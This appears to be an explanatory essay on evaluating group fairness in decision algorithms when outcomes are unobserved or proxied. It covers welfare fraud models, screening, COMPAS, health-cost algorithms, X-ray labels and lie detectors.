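| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

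The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That measure is also practical under selective labels because it requires only the results of investigations and the size of each group. The last row is the false positive rate, which also requires knowing the correct outcome for people the model did not flag. As in Sweden, flags were more often right for the foreign group, but people in that group with nothing to investigate were more likely to be flagged.

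These rates imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients, so the people in the data were very different from a typical population. Error rates measured on them may not apply to ordinary applicants.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had not examined the gap between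 full-time parents and other applicants, which grew.

In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more accurate than theirs. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It went back to caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

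Lighthouse Reports could not determine why the bias reversed. Chance may account for some of it. If half the applicants were women, a 22% difference between the sexes would have a p-value of about 0.16 if the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, and about 0.03 if it wrongly flagged 20%. Reweighting can also balance the errors in one set of past cases without balancing them for new applicants, who may differ from the people caseworkers chose to investigate.

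### Random checks

The most direct remedy is to check some unflagged people at random. In the scanner example, suppose the guards search 1,000 people from each group who did not set off the alarm. They would expect to find about 2 weapons in group A and 5 in group B. With those counts, the 95% interval for the false negative rate would be 3% to 47% in group A and 23% to 69% in group B. The intervals overlap, so 2,000 searches, nearly all of unarmed people, could easily fail to show which group's weapons the scanner misses more often. With 5,000 searches per group, the intervals would be about 10% to 31% in group A and 39% to 59% in group B.

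For the rarest threats, no practical number of random searches would show how often screening misses them. If one passenger in ten million carried a bomb, about one would pass through US airports every six days. The TSA does select some passengers at random for a pat-down, but it can't expect to learn about missed bombs this way.

Random checks work much better when what investigators are looking for is common. In a random sample of Swedish parents' claims, 20.2% contained at least one day that the agency had wrongly paid. If that share held for all 977,730 applications in the Lighthouse Reports analysis, about 197,000 contained a mistake. The model selected 5,082 people, so it would have missed more than 97% of the mistakes even if every selection was correct. An agency that investigates so few people will have a very high false negative rate in every group.

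A random sample gives the false negative rate through a simple relationship:

share of cases caught = share of people flagged × (hit rate among flagged people / hit rate in the random sample).

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's welfare ministry, uses a model to find fraudulent requests for advance payments. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024/25 the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group. If that control group represented all requests, and the model flagged 10% of them, the model would catch about 30% of the fraud. The same calculation for each nationality or age group would give each group's false negative rate, if the sample contained enough fraud from each.

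DWP has not set up random checks on the scale this would require. It told Parliament that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure exactly what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent, and it estimated the annual loss for 2024/25 at between nothing and £60 million. According to Computer Weekly, DWP's 2024 internal assessment found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed. These disparities don't measure how much fraud the model missed in each group.

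Random checks also burden the people chosen. A pat-down takes minutes, but a welfare investigation can mean a home visit and a delayed payment. The selection must be random, which it isn't if officers can skip someone in a hurry. The check must also find whatever is there. If officers search some passengers less thoroughly out of embarrassment, the weapons they miss won't appear in the data.

### Planted weapons

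Testers can create cases with a known answer. Suppose an airport sends 200 people from each group through the scanner carrying dummy weapons. If the scanner misses 20% of the weapons in one group and 50% in the other, the margins of error on the measured false negative rates would be about 6 and 7 percentage points. These 400 tests would distinguish the groups about as well as 10,000 random searches, without searching any innocent passengers. The Cambridge researchers used the same approach when they sent actors past the Essex cameras.

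The results apply to the weapons and testers in the trial. A scanner may detect a steel gun at the waist every time and miss a ceramic knife at the ankle. If testers from one group carry weapons that are easier to detect, the test will show a gap caused by the weapons, so testers from both groups need to carry the same weapons in the same places. Testers also have to resemble the passengers of interest in whatever affects the scanner, such as hair, headwear and prostheses. Even then, the test won't show how many real passengers carry weapons or what kinds.

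The TSA told GAO that it had not done covert testing focused on particular groups of passengers. Some threats are also hard to plant. Techdirt's *GAO Tells TSA It Needs To Make Sure Its Screening Tech* quotes GAO as saying that officials consider live explosives tests infeasible in airports and cannot easily move body scanners to a laboratory. GAO pointed to other measures, such as a national standard for image quality in explosives detection systems. But an image quality test involves no passengers, so it can't show differences between groups.

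### Filling in the missing outcomes

Statisticians can also predict the unobserved outcomes, which is called imputation. In the scanner example, the 19,170 people who set off no alarm include 70 with weapons. Suppose a model predicts this total exactly but spreads the 70 evenly over those people. It assigns about 35 missed weapons to each group, which gives false negative rates of 31% and 41%. The true rates are 20% and 50%, so the estimated gap is 10 points when the true gap is 30, even though the predicted total is correct.

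Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for a similar error in lending. Let *r* be the share of a group that the bank rejects, and *ε* the amount by which a model overestimates repayment among the people it rejected. If the bank wants to know the gap between groups 1 and 0 in the share of people able to repay, then

estimated gap = true gap + (*r*₁*ε*₁ − *r*₀*ε*₀).

If the bank rejects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and the model is 10 percentage points too optimistic about rejected people in both groups, the estimated gap is off by 6 − 2 = 4 points. The errors don't cancel because the bank relies on the model for three times as large a share of group 1. To guarantee a true gap of at most 10 points, the researchers' conditions require both the estimated gap and its error to be at most 5 points.

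The bank can't measure *ε* directly, because it has no outcomes for the people it rejected. It can estimate *ε* by giving extra weight to accepted people who resemble rejected ones. If the bank accepts one in ten applicants with a certain profile, each accepted applicant counts ten times. This works only under two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features would repay equally often. The second, called overlap, is that everyone has some chance of acceptance.

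*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that versions of these two assumptions are enough to estimate the best available tradeoffs between accuracy and fairness. In lending, the first assumption fails if loan officers act on impressions that they don't record. It also fails for a weapons scanner, because the weapon itself helps to set off the alarm. If the alarm goes off for only one of two passengers with the same age, sex and clothing, that passenger is more likely to be armed. The second assumption fails under any fixed threshold, since nobody below it gets checked.

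Valdrighi and colleagues address the overlap problem by having their lending algorithm sometimes accept people it would otherwise refuse. In semi-synthetic simulations, the algorithm's fairness and performance were comparable to an algorithm's with access to every true outcome. A real bank would lose money on some of these loans, and borrowers who couldn't repay would suffer.

### Worst-case bounds

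An evaluator who doesn't want to guess the missing outcomes can report the full range of possible error rates. For the scanner, the false negative rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99% in both groups, a range too wide to be useful. Knowing that at most 2% of each group carries weapons narrows the range to 0% to 60% in group A and 0% to 75% in group B.

If we assume instead that both groups have the same number of people with weapons, *c*, the scanner detects 80/*c* of them in group A and 50/*c* in group B. We can't calculate either rate without knowing *c*, but the rate in group A is 1.6 times as high. Even if the numbers differ, the scanner misses a larger share in group B as long as group B has at least 63% as many people with weapons as group A. An evaluator can publish this threshold and let readers judge whether group B is likely to meet it.

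Wide bounds can also be informative. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how often the US tax authority audits Black taxpayers. Neither the researchers nor the authority knew anyone's race, so the researchers could only calculate that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate for others. Even the lowest value in that range is a large disparity.

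Liu and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to a choice between algorithms. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by how close the groups' selection rates are. An algorithm is efficient if no other algorithm could do better on one of these measures without doing worse on another. They check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm efficient. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

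This is possible because some improvements don't depend on the missing outcomes. Suppose a scanner flags everyone with a certain kind of belt buckle, and searches show that only 3% of these people have weapons. Ignoring the buckle would produce 3 misses per 100 such people instead of 97 false alarms, whatever is true of everyone else. If the buckles are equally common in both groups, the gap in selection rates would not change. But the measure of accuracy counts a missed weapon and a false alarm as equally bad, and few airports would accept 3 missed weapons to avoid 97 false alarms.

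## What happens when a proxy stands in for the true outcome?

An evaluator who relies on a proxy has a label for every case, but the data don't show which labels are wrong. Guards at a weapons scanner at least know which people they haven't searched.

Social scientists use the word "construct" for what a proxy stands in for, such as medical need when the proxy is the cost of care. Jacobs and Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that many of the harms people blame on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its proxy. They borrow tests from psychology, education and political science to look for such mismatches.

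A reliable measure gives about the same result when it measures the same thing twice. Many US school districts rate teachers by the change in their students' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores were probably a poor measure of it.

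A reliable proxy can still measure the wrong thing, which is a problem of validity. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. The examples below apply them to health costs.

| Aspect | Question | If cost is the proxy for medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Sick people do generally cost more to treat |
| Content validity | Does the proxy capture the whole construct and nothing else? | Cost also depends on access to care |
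| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the construct? | Cost should rise with the number of illnesses |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs by mistake? | Equally ill patients of different races should cost the same |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Patients with equal costs should have similar blood pressure |
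| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | Costs should be higher where illness is known to be more common |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Healthier patients may get help before sicker ones |

Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can easily pass some of these tests for the wrong reasons. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that predict arrests, but this would not show that any of them predicts crime. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to LLM judges, language models that rate the output of other systems. For instance, a judge that gave longer answers higher marks regardless of quality would lack discriminant validity.

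### From errors in the proxy to errors in the rates

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend, and an evaluator uses new arrests as the proxy for reoffending. In each of two groups, A and B, 20% of people reoffend. The tool flags 80% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. The police never arrest an innocent person, but they miss 10% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
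|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 200 | 200 |
| Innocent people whom the tool flags | 80 | 80 |
| Reoffenders whom the police miss | 20 | 100 |
| Missed reoffenders whom the tool flags | 16 | 80 |
| People with no new arrest | 820 | 900 |
| Measured false positive rate | 96 / 820 = 11.7% | 160 / 900 = 17.8% |

The tool's true error rates are the same in both groups, but its false positive rate looks about 1.5 times as high in group B. The extra "false positives" are reoffenders whom the tool flagged correctly and the police never caught.

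To write this as a formula, let *p* be the true base rate and TPR the true positive rate, the share of true positives that the tool flags. Let *m* be the share of true positives that the proxy misses, and *e* the share of true negatives that it wrongly records as positive. Then

measured FPR = [FPR × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*) + TPR × *p* × *m*] / [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*) + *p* × *m*].

The formula assumes that, among people in the same group with the same true outcome, the proxy's errors are unrelated to the tool's flags. The measured false positive rate is then a weighted average of the actual false positive rate and the true positive rate. The true positive rate usually has a small weight but is much larger. In group B, reoffenders make up 11% of the people with no new arrest, so the measured rate is 0.89 × 10% + 0.11 × 80%, or about 17.8%.

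Real inequality can disappear from the measured rates in the same way. If the tool wrongly flagged 130 of the 800 innocent people in group A, its true false positive rate there would be 16%, compared with 10% in group B. The measured rate in group A would be (130 + 16) / 820 = 17.8%, the same as group B's measured rate.

A proxy that is equally inaccurate for both groups can also create a gap in measured error rates. Suppose 10% of one group and 40% of the other reoffend, and the police miss 30% of reoffenders in each. A tool with the same true error rates in both groups could then have measured false positive rates of 12% and 22%, because reoffenders make up a larger share of the people with no new arrest in the second group.

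Proxy errors affect some rates more than others. In the original example, the measured false negative rate is 20% in both groups, which is correct, because the police catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often. The true positive predictive value (PPV) is 67% in both groups, but the measured PPV is 60% in group A and 33% in group B. If the police instead caught every reoffender but arrested 5% of innocent people, the measured false positive rate would be correct, but the measured false negative rate would rise to 32%.

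The independence assumption often fails. A tool that counts prior arrests tends to give low scores to people the police seldom arrest, and those people are also less likely to have a new arrest on record. In group B, the tool fails to flag 40 of the 200 reoffenders, so the true false negative rate is 20%. If the police miss all 40, everyone they catch was flagged and the measured rate is zero. If all 40 are among the 100 they catch, the measured rate is 40%.

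### Health costs as a measure of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. They choose the patients with commercial algorithms that predict future medical costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to study one widely used algorithm. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk entered the selection process for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

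The algorithm looked fair when judged by its own label, cost. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the following year. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while white patients had 3.8.

The two results are compatible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Poorer patients can find it harder to reach a doctor even when they have insurance, and Black patients may have less trust in doctors or receive worse treatment from them. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it predicted costs accurately and so reproduced the difference in spending.

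To find problems like this, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which one imagines that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what would still be wrong. Here, a perfect predictor of cost would still rank a sick patient who can't get to a doctor below a healthier one who can.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

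| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Every model did reasonably well on the outcomes it wasn't trained to predict, so a developer who checked only overall performance could have defended any of the three labels. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last. A proxy that agrees well with other measures on average can still disagree with them for one group, so evaluators need to test its validity separately for each group.

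Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

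The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the records, so the count may be too low for people who see doctors less often. If that was true of Black patients, the study understated the difference in health. Black patients were also sicker by blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measurements, which supports the main finding. But the programme is meant to help the patients who will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues adopted the health systems' assumption that these are the sickest patients and did not test it, though it may not always hold.

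### Labels taken from X-ray reports

Large collections of chest X-rays, such as MIMIC-CXR, have too many images for doctors to label by hand. In MIMIC-CXR, a program reads the radiologist's written report and assigns labels such as "No Finding", which means no sign of disease. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist check 1,200 reports with that label. The label was correct for only 64.1% of them.

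If a classifier detects disease in an X-ray wrongly labeled as disease-free, the evaluation counts the correct answer as an error. The labels were least accurate for patients aged 80 or older and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. The classifiers also appeared to perform worst on the oldest patients, so label errors may account for part of that gap. Older patients' X-rays may also be harder to interpret, because these patients often have several illnesses.

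Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in label quality by sex or ethnicity. They had about 200 reports for each combination of the two, so the margin of error on a difference between two combinations is about 9 percentage points. The radiologist saw only the reports, not the images, so the check could not detect a disease that the original radiologist had missed. It also covered only reports labelled "No Finding", so it can't measure how often the program failed to give that label to a healthy patient's report.

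The researchers also compared the classifier's predictions with three hospital outcomes: whether the patient survived the stay, whether the whole stay lasted less than ten days, and whether the patient left within a week of the X-ray. Calibration had looked similar across groups when they used the "No Finding" labels, but it differed by age when they used lengths of stay. The comparison can't show which proxy is right. The difference could be a sign of bias in the original labels, but it could also arise without such bias if hospitals keep older patients longer for the same condition.

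### How much hidden reoffending would change the verdict on COMPAS?

Nobody can check the arrest records the way the radiologist checked the X-ray reports, because nobody knows who reoffended without getting caught. An evaluator can instead run a sensitivity analysis, which tests how wrong the records would have to be to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*.

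They first assumed that there were no false arrests and, for simplicity, that the records were complete for Black defendants. Under these assumptions, which they called implausible, the only errors left to study are in the records of white defendants who reoffended without a new arrest.

Next, they chose an amount of error. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true reoffending rate among white defendants would match the recorded rate among Black defendants. In ProPublica's data, that 12% would be about 295 people, all from the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest.

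They then calculated the possible error rates. Let *h* be the number of hidden reoffenders, and *k* the number of them whom COMPAS flagged. With ProPublica's counts for white defendants,

FPR = (349 − *k*) / (1,488 − *h*), FNR = (461 + *h* − *k*) / (966 + *h*), and PPV = (505 + *k*) / 854.

The data don't determine *k*, so the analysis has to cover every possible value. The table gives the two extremes and a middle case in which COMPAS flagged hidden reoffenders at the same rate as those the police caught.

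| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White defendants, no hidden reoffenders flagged | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White defendants, 52% of them flagged | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White defendants, all of them flagged | 5% | 37% | 94% |

In every row, white defendants still have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants, which was ProPublica's main finding. In the middle case, the gap in false positives grows from 21 to 29 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues also proved that hidden reoffending of this kind can't shrink both gaps at once. The gap in false positives shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negatives shrinks only if it flagged more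 than 52%.

The last step is to find the smallest error that would overturn the result. The gap in false positives would close only if 710 white defendants, 29% of the white defendants, had reoffended without getting caught and COMPAS had rated all of them low risk. No amount of undetected reoffending by white defendants could close the gap in false negatives. Even if all 349 flagged white defendants without a new arrest had reoffended, the false negative rate for white defendants would still be 35%.

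Northpointe's defence, that flags are about equally reliable for both groups, is much more fragile. If 33 of those 349 people had reoffended, flags would be equally reliable for white and Black defendants. With more than 33, they would be more reliable for white defendants. If 295 had reoffended, a flag would be right 94% of the time for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues also tested whether people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. COMPAS passed this test on the recorded data, but 20 hidden white reoffenders with a score of 8 would be enough to make it fail.

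The support for ProPublica depends on the assumption about Black defendants' records. If about 500 flagged Black defendants had reoffended without a new arrest, and no white defendants had, the two false positive rates would be equal. The police would then have missed a fifth of Black reoffenders and no white ones, the reverse of the usual concern about policing.

Sensitivity analysis can also weaken evidence of bias. On sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a tool that the researchers built themselves appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. The records showed 13,552 white reoffenders. Another 1,001 whose reoffending went unrecorded, or 6.9% of the new total, could explain the whole discrepancy.

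### Choosing a plausible range

An analyst can calculate the tipping point, such as the 710 hidden reoffenders, from the recorded data and assumptions about which errors are possible, but needs outside evidence to judge whether it is realistic. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing have little effect on arrests. An analyst should therefore allow for a much larger error in drug arrests than in arrests for violent crime.

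Studies of wrongful arrests and convictions can help set the range, and so can surveys that ask people about their own crimes. These sources have errors too, which may differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach mention research finding that men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by a larger amount. When an expert can recheck some of the labels, as with the X-ray reports, the range can come from the recheck. The 12% in the COMPAS analysis shows what would follow if the groups reoffended equally often. It came from none of these sources and isn't an estimate of how many people the police missed.

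Analysts can narrow the range of possible values by adding assumptions about who the hidden cases are. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built software that takes a diagram of how the errors arise and a limit on the share of wrong labels, then searches for the highest and lowest values a fairness measure could have. The software reproduced Fogliato and colleagues' bounds for COMPAS. When Fawkes and colleagues also assumed that, among people with the same group and true outcome, whether reoffending was hidden was unrelated to anything else about them, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value.

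That precision comes entirely from the assumption, which the arrest data can't confirm. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. They recommend starting the analysis with as few assumptions as possible, so that readers can see how much each added one changes the result.

### When decisions change the outcome

Guerdan and colleagues describe five ways a recorded outcome can differ from the one people care about. The examples below apply them to a school that uses a model to choose which students to tutor.

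| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs from the construct | Exam marks stand in for understanding |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A student passes because of the tutoring |
| Selective labels | The outcome of the other decision is unknown | Nobody knows how a tutored student would have done alone |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics | Teachers mostly tutored students with poor attendance |
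| Confounding | Something affected both the decision and the outcome, and nobody recorded it | Teachers tutored students who they knew had trouble at home |

Measurement error can affect any label, but the other four arise only when the decision can influence the outcome, as it does in most real uses of these tools.

Intervening more often in one group can make a model appear to produce more false positives for that group, even when the exam measures understanding perfectly. Suppose the model flags 100 students in each group, all of whom would fail without help. The school tutors 80 of them in group A and 20 in group B, and half of the tutored students in each group pass. An evaluator who compares the flags with the exam results will count 40 false positives in group A and 10 in group B, although every flag was correct.

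Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. They looked for three of these problems: proxies, unrepresentative samples, and outcomes that depend on an organisation's own policies. For example, a bank's high interest rates can cause some borrowers to default. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

They then trained models to satisfy various fairness measures on each dataset and calculated how unfair the models could be if some of the data were wrong. Equal selection rates were the most robust, since they don't depend on the outcome. Equal error rates were less robust, and equal predictive values were the least robust.

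Combining label errors with missing data made the results much less certain. The researchers trained a model on US census records to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing from the data, the true gap between groups could be as large as the measure allows. This is a worst case, in which the errors fall where they widen the gap most. Evidence about whose labels are wrong could rule out this case, but a good score on the recorded labels could not.

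## Can lie detection and credibility assessment be scored by group?

Whether someone is lying depends on what they believe, and usually only they know that. A traveller who gives the wrong departure date by mistake isn't lying. Airline records can show which date was right, but an evaluator measuring how often a lie detector accuses honest women or honest Black people has to know who was honest.

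*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that looks for lies in text. Only 12% used statements that researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of a video. In 38%, researchers told people to lie or be honest but couldn't verify what they then wrote. Another 26% inferred whether a statement was a lie from something else, such as a judge's decision or the impressions of human raters. Those impressions are a poor guide, since people correctly distinguish lies from truth only about 54% of the time, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025).

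When half the statements were lies, the software was right 74% of the time overall, but its accuracy varied with how the statements were labeled. After adjusting for other differences between studies, accuracy was 82% when the statements could be checked, 88% when the labels came from unchecked instructions to lie, and 77% when the labels were inferred from plausible evidence such as verdicts. An evaluator who compared English speakers in an online experiment with Arabic speakers in court could therefore find an 11-point gap caused only by the difference in labeling.

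### Lies told on instruction

A polygraph records heart rate and other physical responses while an examiner asks questions. In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock theft and deny it, and the others deny it honestly. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, found 52 usable laboratory datasets with 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index was 0.86, so the test would rank a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 86% of the time.

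Because the researchers assign the roles, they can calculate both error rates for any group with enough volunteers. But the volunteers have almost nothing to lose. In a police station, fear might make liars easier to catch or make honest people react as liars do. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the reactions examiners expect from liars. Suppose 15% of honest people in each of two groups fail in the laboratory. If one group has more reason to expect disbelief, the share of honest people who fail at a police station might be 20% in one group and 35% in the other, a gap the laboratory study would not have revealed.

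The lies in most text studies are also artificial, because they are made-up stories, whereas real liars often change one detail of a true account. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested software on lies of the latter kind, and the best model was right only 64% of the time.

### Confessions that the test helped to produce

Studies of real investigations often use confessions as labels. But a suspect may confess because they failed a polygraph, and the confession then counts as proof that the test was right. The National Research Council accepted only seven field datasets, with 582 tests in total. Their median accuracy index was 0.89, slightly higher than the laboratory result, and this problem with confessions may have inflated it.

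The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test. Police get confessions from 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass. Group A below has these figures, and groups B and C are variations on them.

| Per 300 guilty suspects | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Fail and confess | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) | 54 (36%) |
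| Pass and confess | 10 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 9 (6%) |
| Share of all guilty suspects who fail | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Share of confessed suspects who fail | 86% | 67% | 86% |

A study based on confessions would report that the test detects guilt much better in group A than in group B, although it works equally well in both. It would also report no difference between A and C, although the test misses half the guilty suspects in C and a third in A. In general,

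odds of failing among those who confess = odds of failing among all the guilty × *k*,

where *k* is how many times as likely a guilty suspect is to confess after failing as after passing. In group A, the true odds are 2 to 1 and *k* is 3, so the measured odds are 6 to 1. The value of *k* could easily differ between groups if interrogators press some suspects harder or if some are more likely to have a lawyer with them. The study can't calculate *k*, because it doesn't know how many of the people who never confessed were guilty.

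False positive rates have the same problem. Suppose 60 of 300 innocent suspects fail, a rate of 20%. When a suspect passes, the police keep looking and get a confession from the real culprit 30% of the time. When a suspect fails, they mostly stop looking and get one only 10% of the time. The study can then confirm the innocence of 72 people who passed and 6 who failed, so it reports a false positive rate of 6/78, or about 8%. If an innocent person who fails is pressured into confessing, the study counts the false positive as a correct result.

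Researchers could keep the polygraph result from affecting the interrogation by showing the examiner another person's readings instead of the real ones. The National Research Council suggested this, but it found no field experiments on polygraph accuracy.

### Verdicts and asylum decisions

Using verdicts as ground truth can hide a bias that a tool shares with the court. Suppose 100 honest witnesses from each of two groups testify, and courts disbelieve 10 from group A and 30 from group B. A tool that flags exactly those 40 people has false positive rates of 10% and 30%, but its error rate measured against the courts' decisions is zero for both groups.

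Asylum decisions are even harder to check. An officer may have to decide whether to believe an account of persecution with no documents or witnesses to support it, and later events rarely show whether it was true. Even tracking refused applicants after they return home wouldn't provide a reliable label, because someone who told the truth may come to no harm and someone who lied may be attacked for another reason.

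An asylum appeal gives a second opinion, often on much the same evidence, and only some people manage to appeal. Suppose officers refuse 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 800 in group A find a lawyer and appeal, compared with 300 in group B. If a quarter of the appeals succeed in each group, appeals overturn 20% of the refusals in group A and 7.5% in group B. The whole difference could come from access to lawyers rather than from officers making more mistakes about group A. Appeals by applicants also can't reveal the lies that officers believed, since people who get asylum have little reason to appeal.

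### Polygraph results by race and sex

The National Research Council found only two studies that compared polygraph accuracy by the race of the person tested. One had 40 polygraph records, too few for a firm conclusion. The other used 375 tests given by trainees at the US Defense Department's polygraph school and found no significant difference in accuracy between Black and white people.

The second study also mentioned an earlier set of 1,141 tests from the same school, in which false positives were significantly more common among the 81 honest Black examinees than among the 320 honest white ones. Nobody published a report on these data, and the review doesn't give the two rates. But if about 15% of the honest white examinees failed, the gap must have been at least 9 percentage points to be significant with groups of this size. The result is weak evidence because it is unpublished and comes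 from a training class, but it deserved a follow-up.

Most studies of sex differences found no reliable gap. The only study on ethnicity compared Bedouin groups in Israel and was too poorly reported to interpret. Polygraph supporters now claim at least 90% accuracy, but *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) concluded that the quality of the research had changed little since the 2003 review, which described the test's error rate as unknown.

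### The iBorderCtrl trials

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up checks at its land borders on people from outside the EU. It included an automatic lie detector. Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions from home by webcam, and software would look for signs of lying in tiny facial movements, such as an eye half closing.

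*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of an early version of the system on 32 volunteers, who packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions about themselves and the suitcase. Fifteen told the truth. The other 17 had a false identity and a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. Although the system was meant for non-EU travellers, 22 of the volunteers were white Europeans and 10 were Asian or Arabic. Twenty-two were men and 10 were women.

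The software's accuracy was about 97% when its training data included other moments from the same people's interviews. To test it on new people, the researchers repeatedly held back one honest and one deceptive volunteer and trained it on the other 30. Over nine pairs, average accuracy fell to 76% for honest people and 74% for deceptive ones. The researchers published the sex, ethnicity and score of everyone in these pairs, so we can calculate the averages by group.

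| | Honest interviews | Average accuracy | Deceptive interviews | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White European | 5 | 76% | 7 | 72% |
| Asian or Arabic | 4 | 75% | 2 | 79% |
| Men | 8 | 80% | 4 | 57% |
| Women | 1 | 38% | 5 | 87% |

Among honest people, the results for the two ethnic groups are almost identical, but with five interviews in one group and four in the other, the margin of error on the difference is more than 40 percentage points. The results for men and women are consistent with a system that tends to classify women as liars. This could easily happen because 7 of the 10 women in the data were playing liars, compared with 10 of the 22 men, so software could improve its score by associating women's faces with deception. But the test included only one honest woman, which is far too few to show that the software did this.

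Crockett, O'Shea and Khan later compared the sexes directly in *Automated Deception Detection of Males and Females From Non-Verbal Facial Micro-Gestures* (2020). The software did worse on both men and women when it was trained on both sexes than when it was trained only on the sex being tested. Apart from the effect of how common each sex was in the data, they found no striking disadvantage for either. Their dataset had 86,584 one-second slices of video, almost exactly as many as the 2018 study, so it probably came from the same 32 people. Thousands of slices from one woman's interview show little about how well the software would work on other women.

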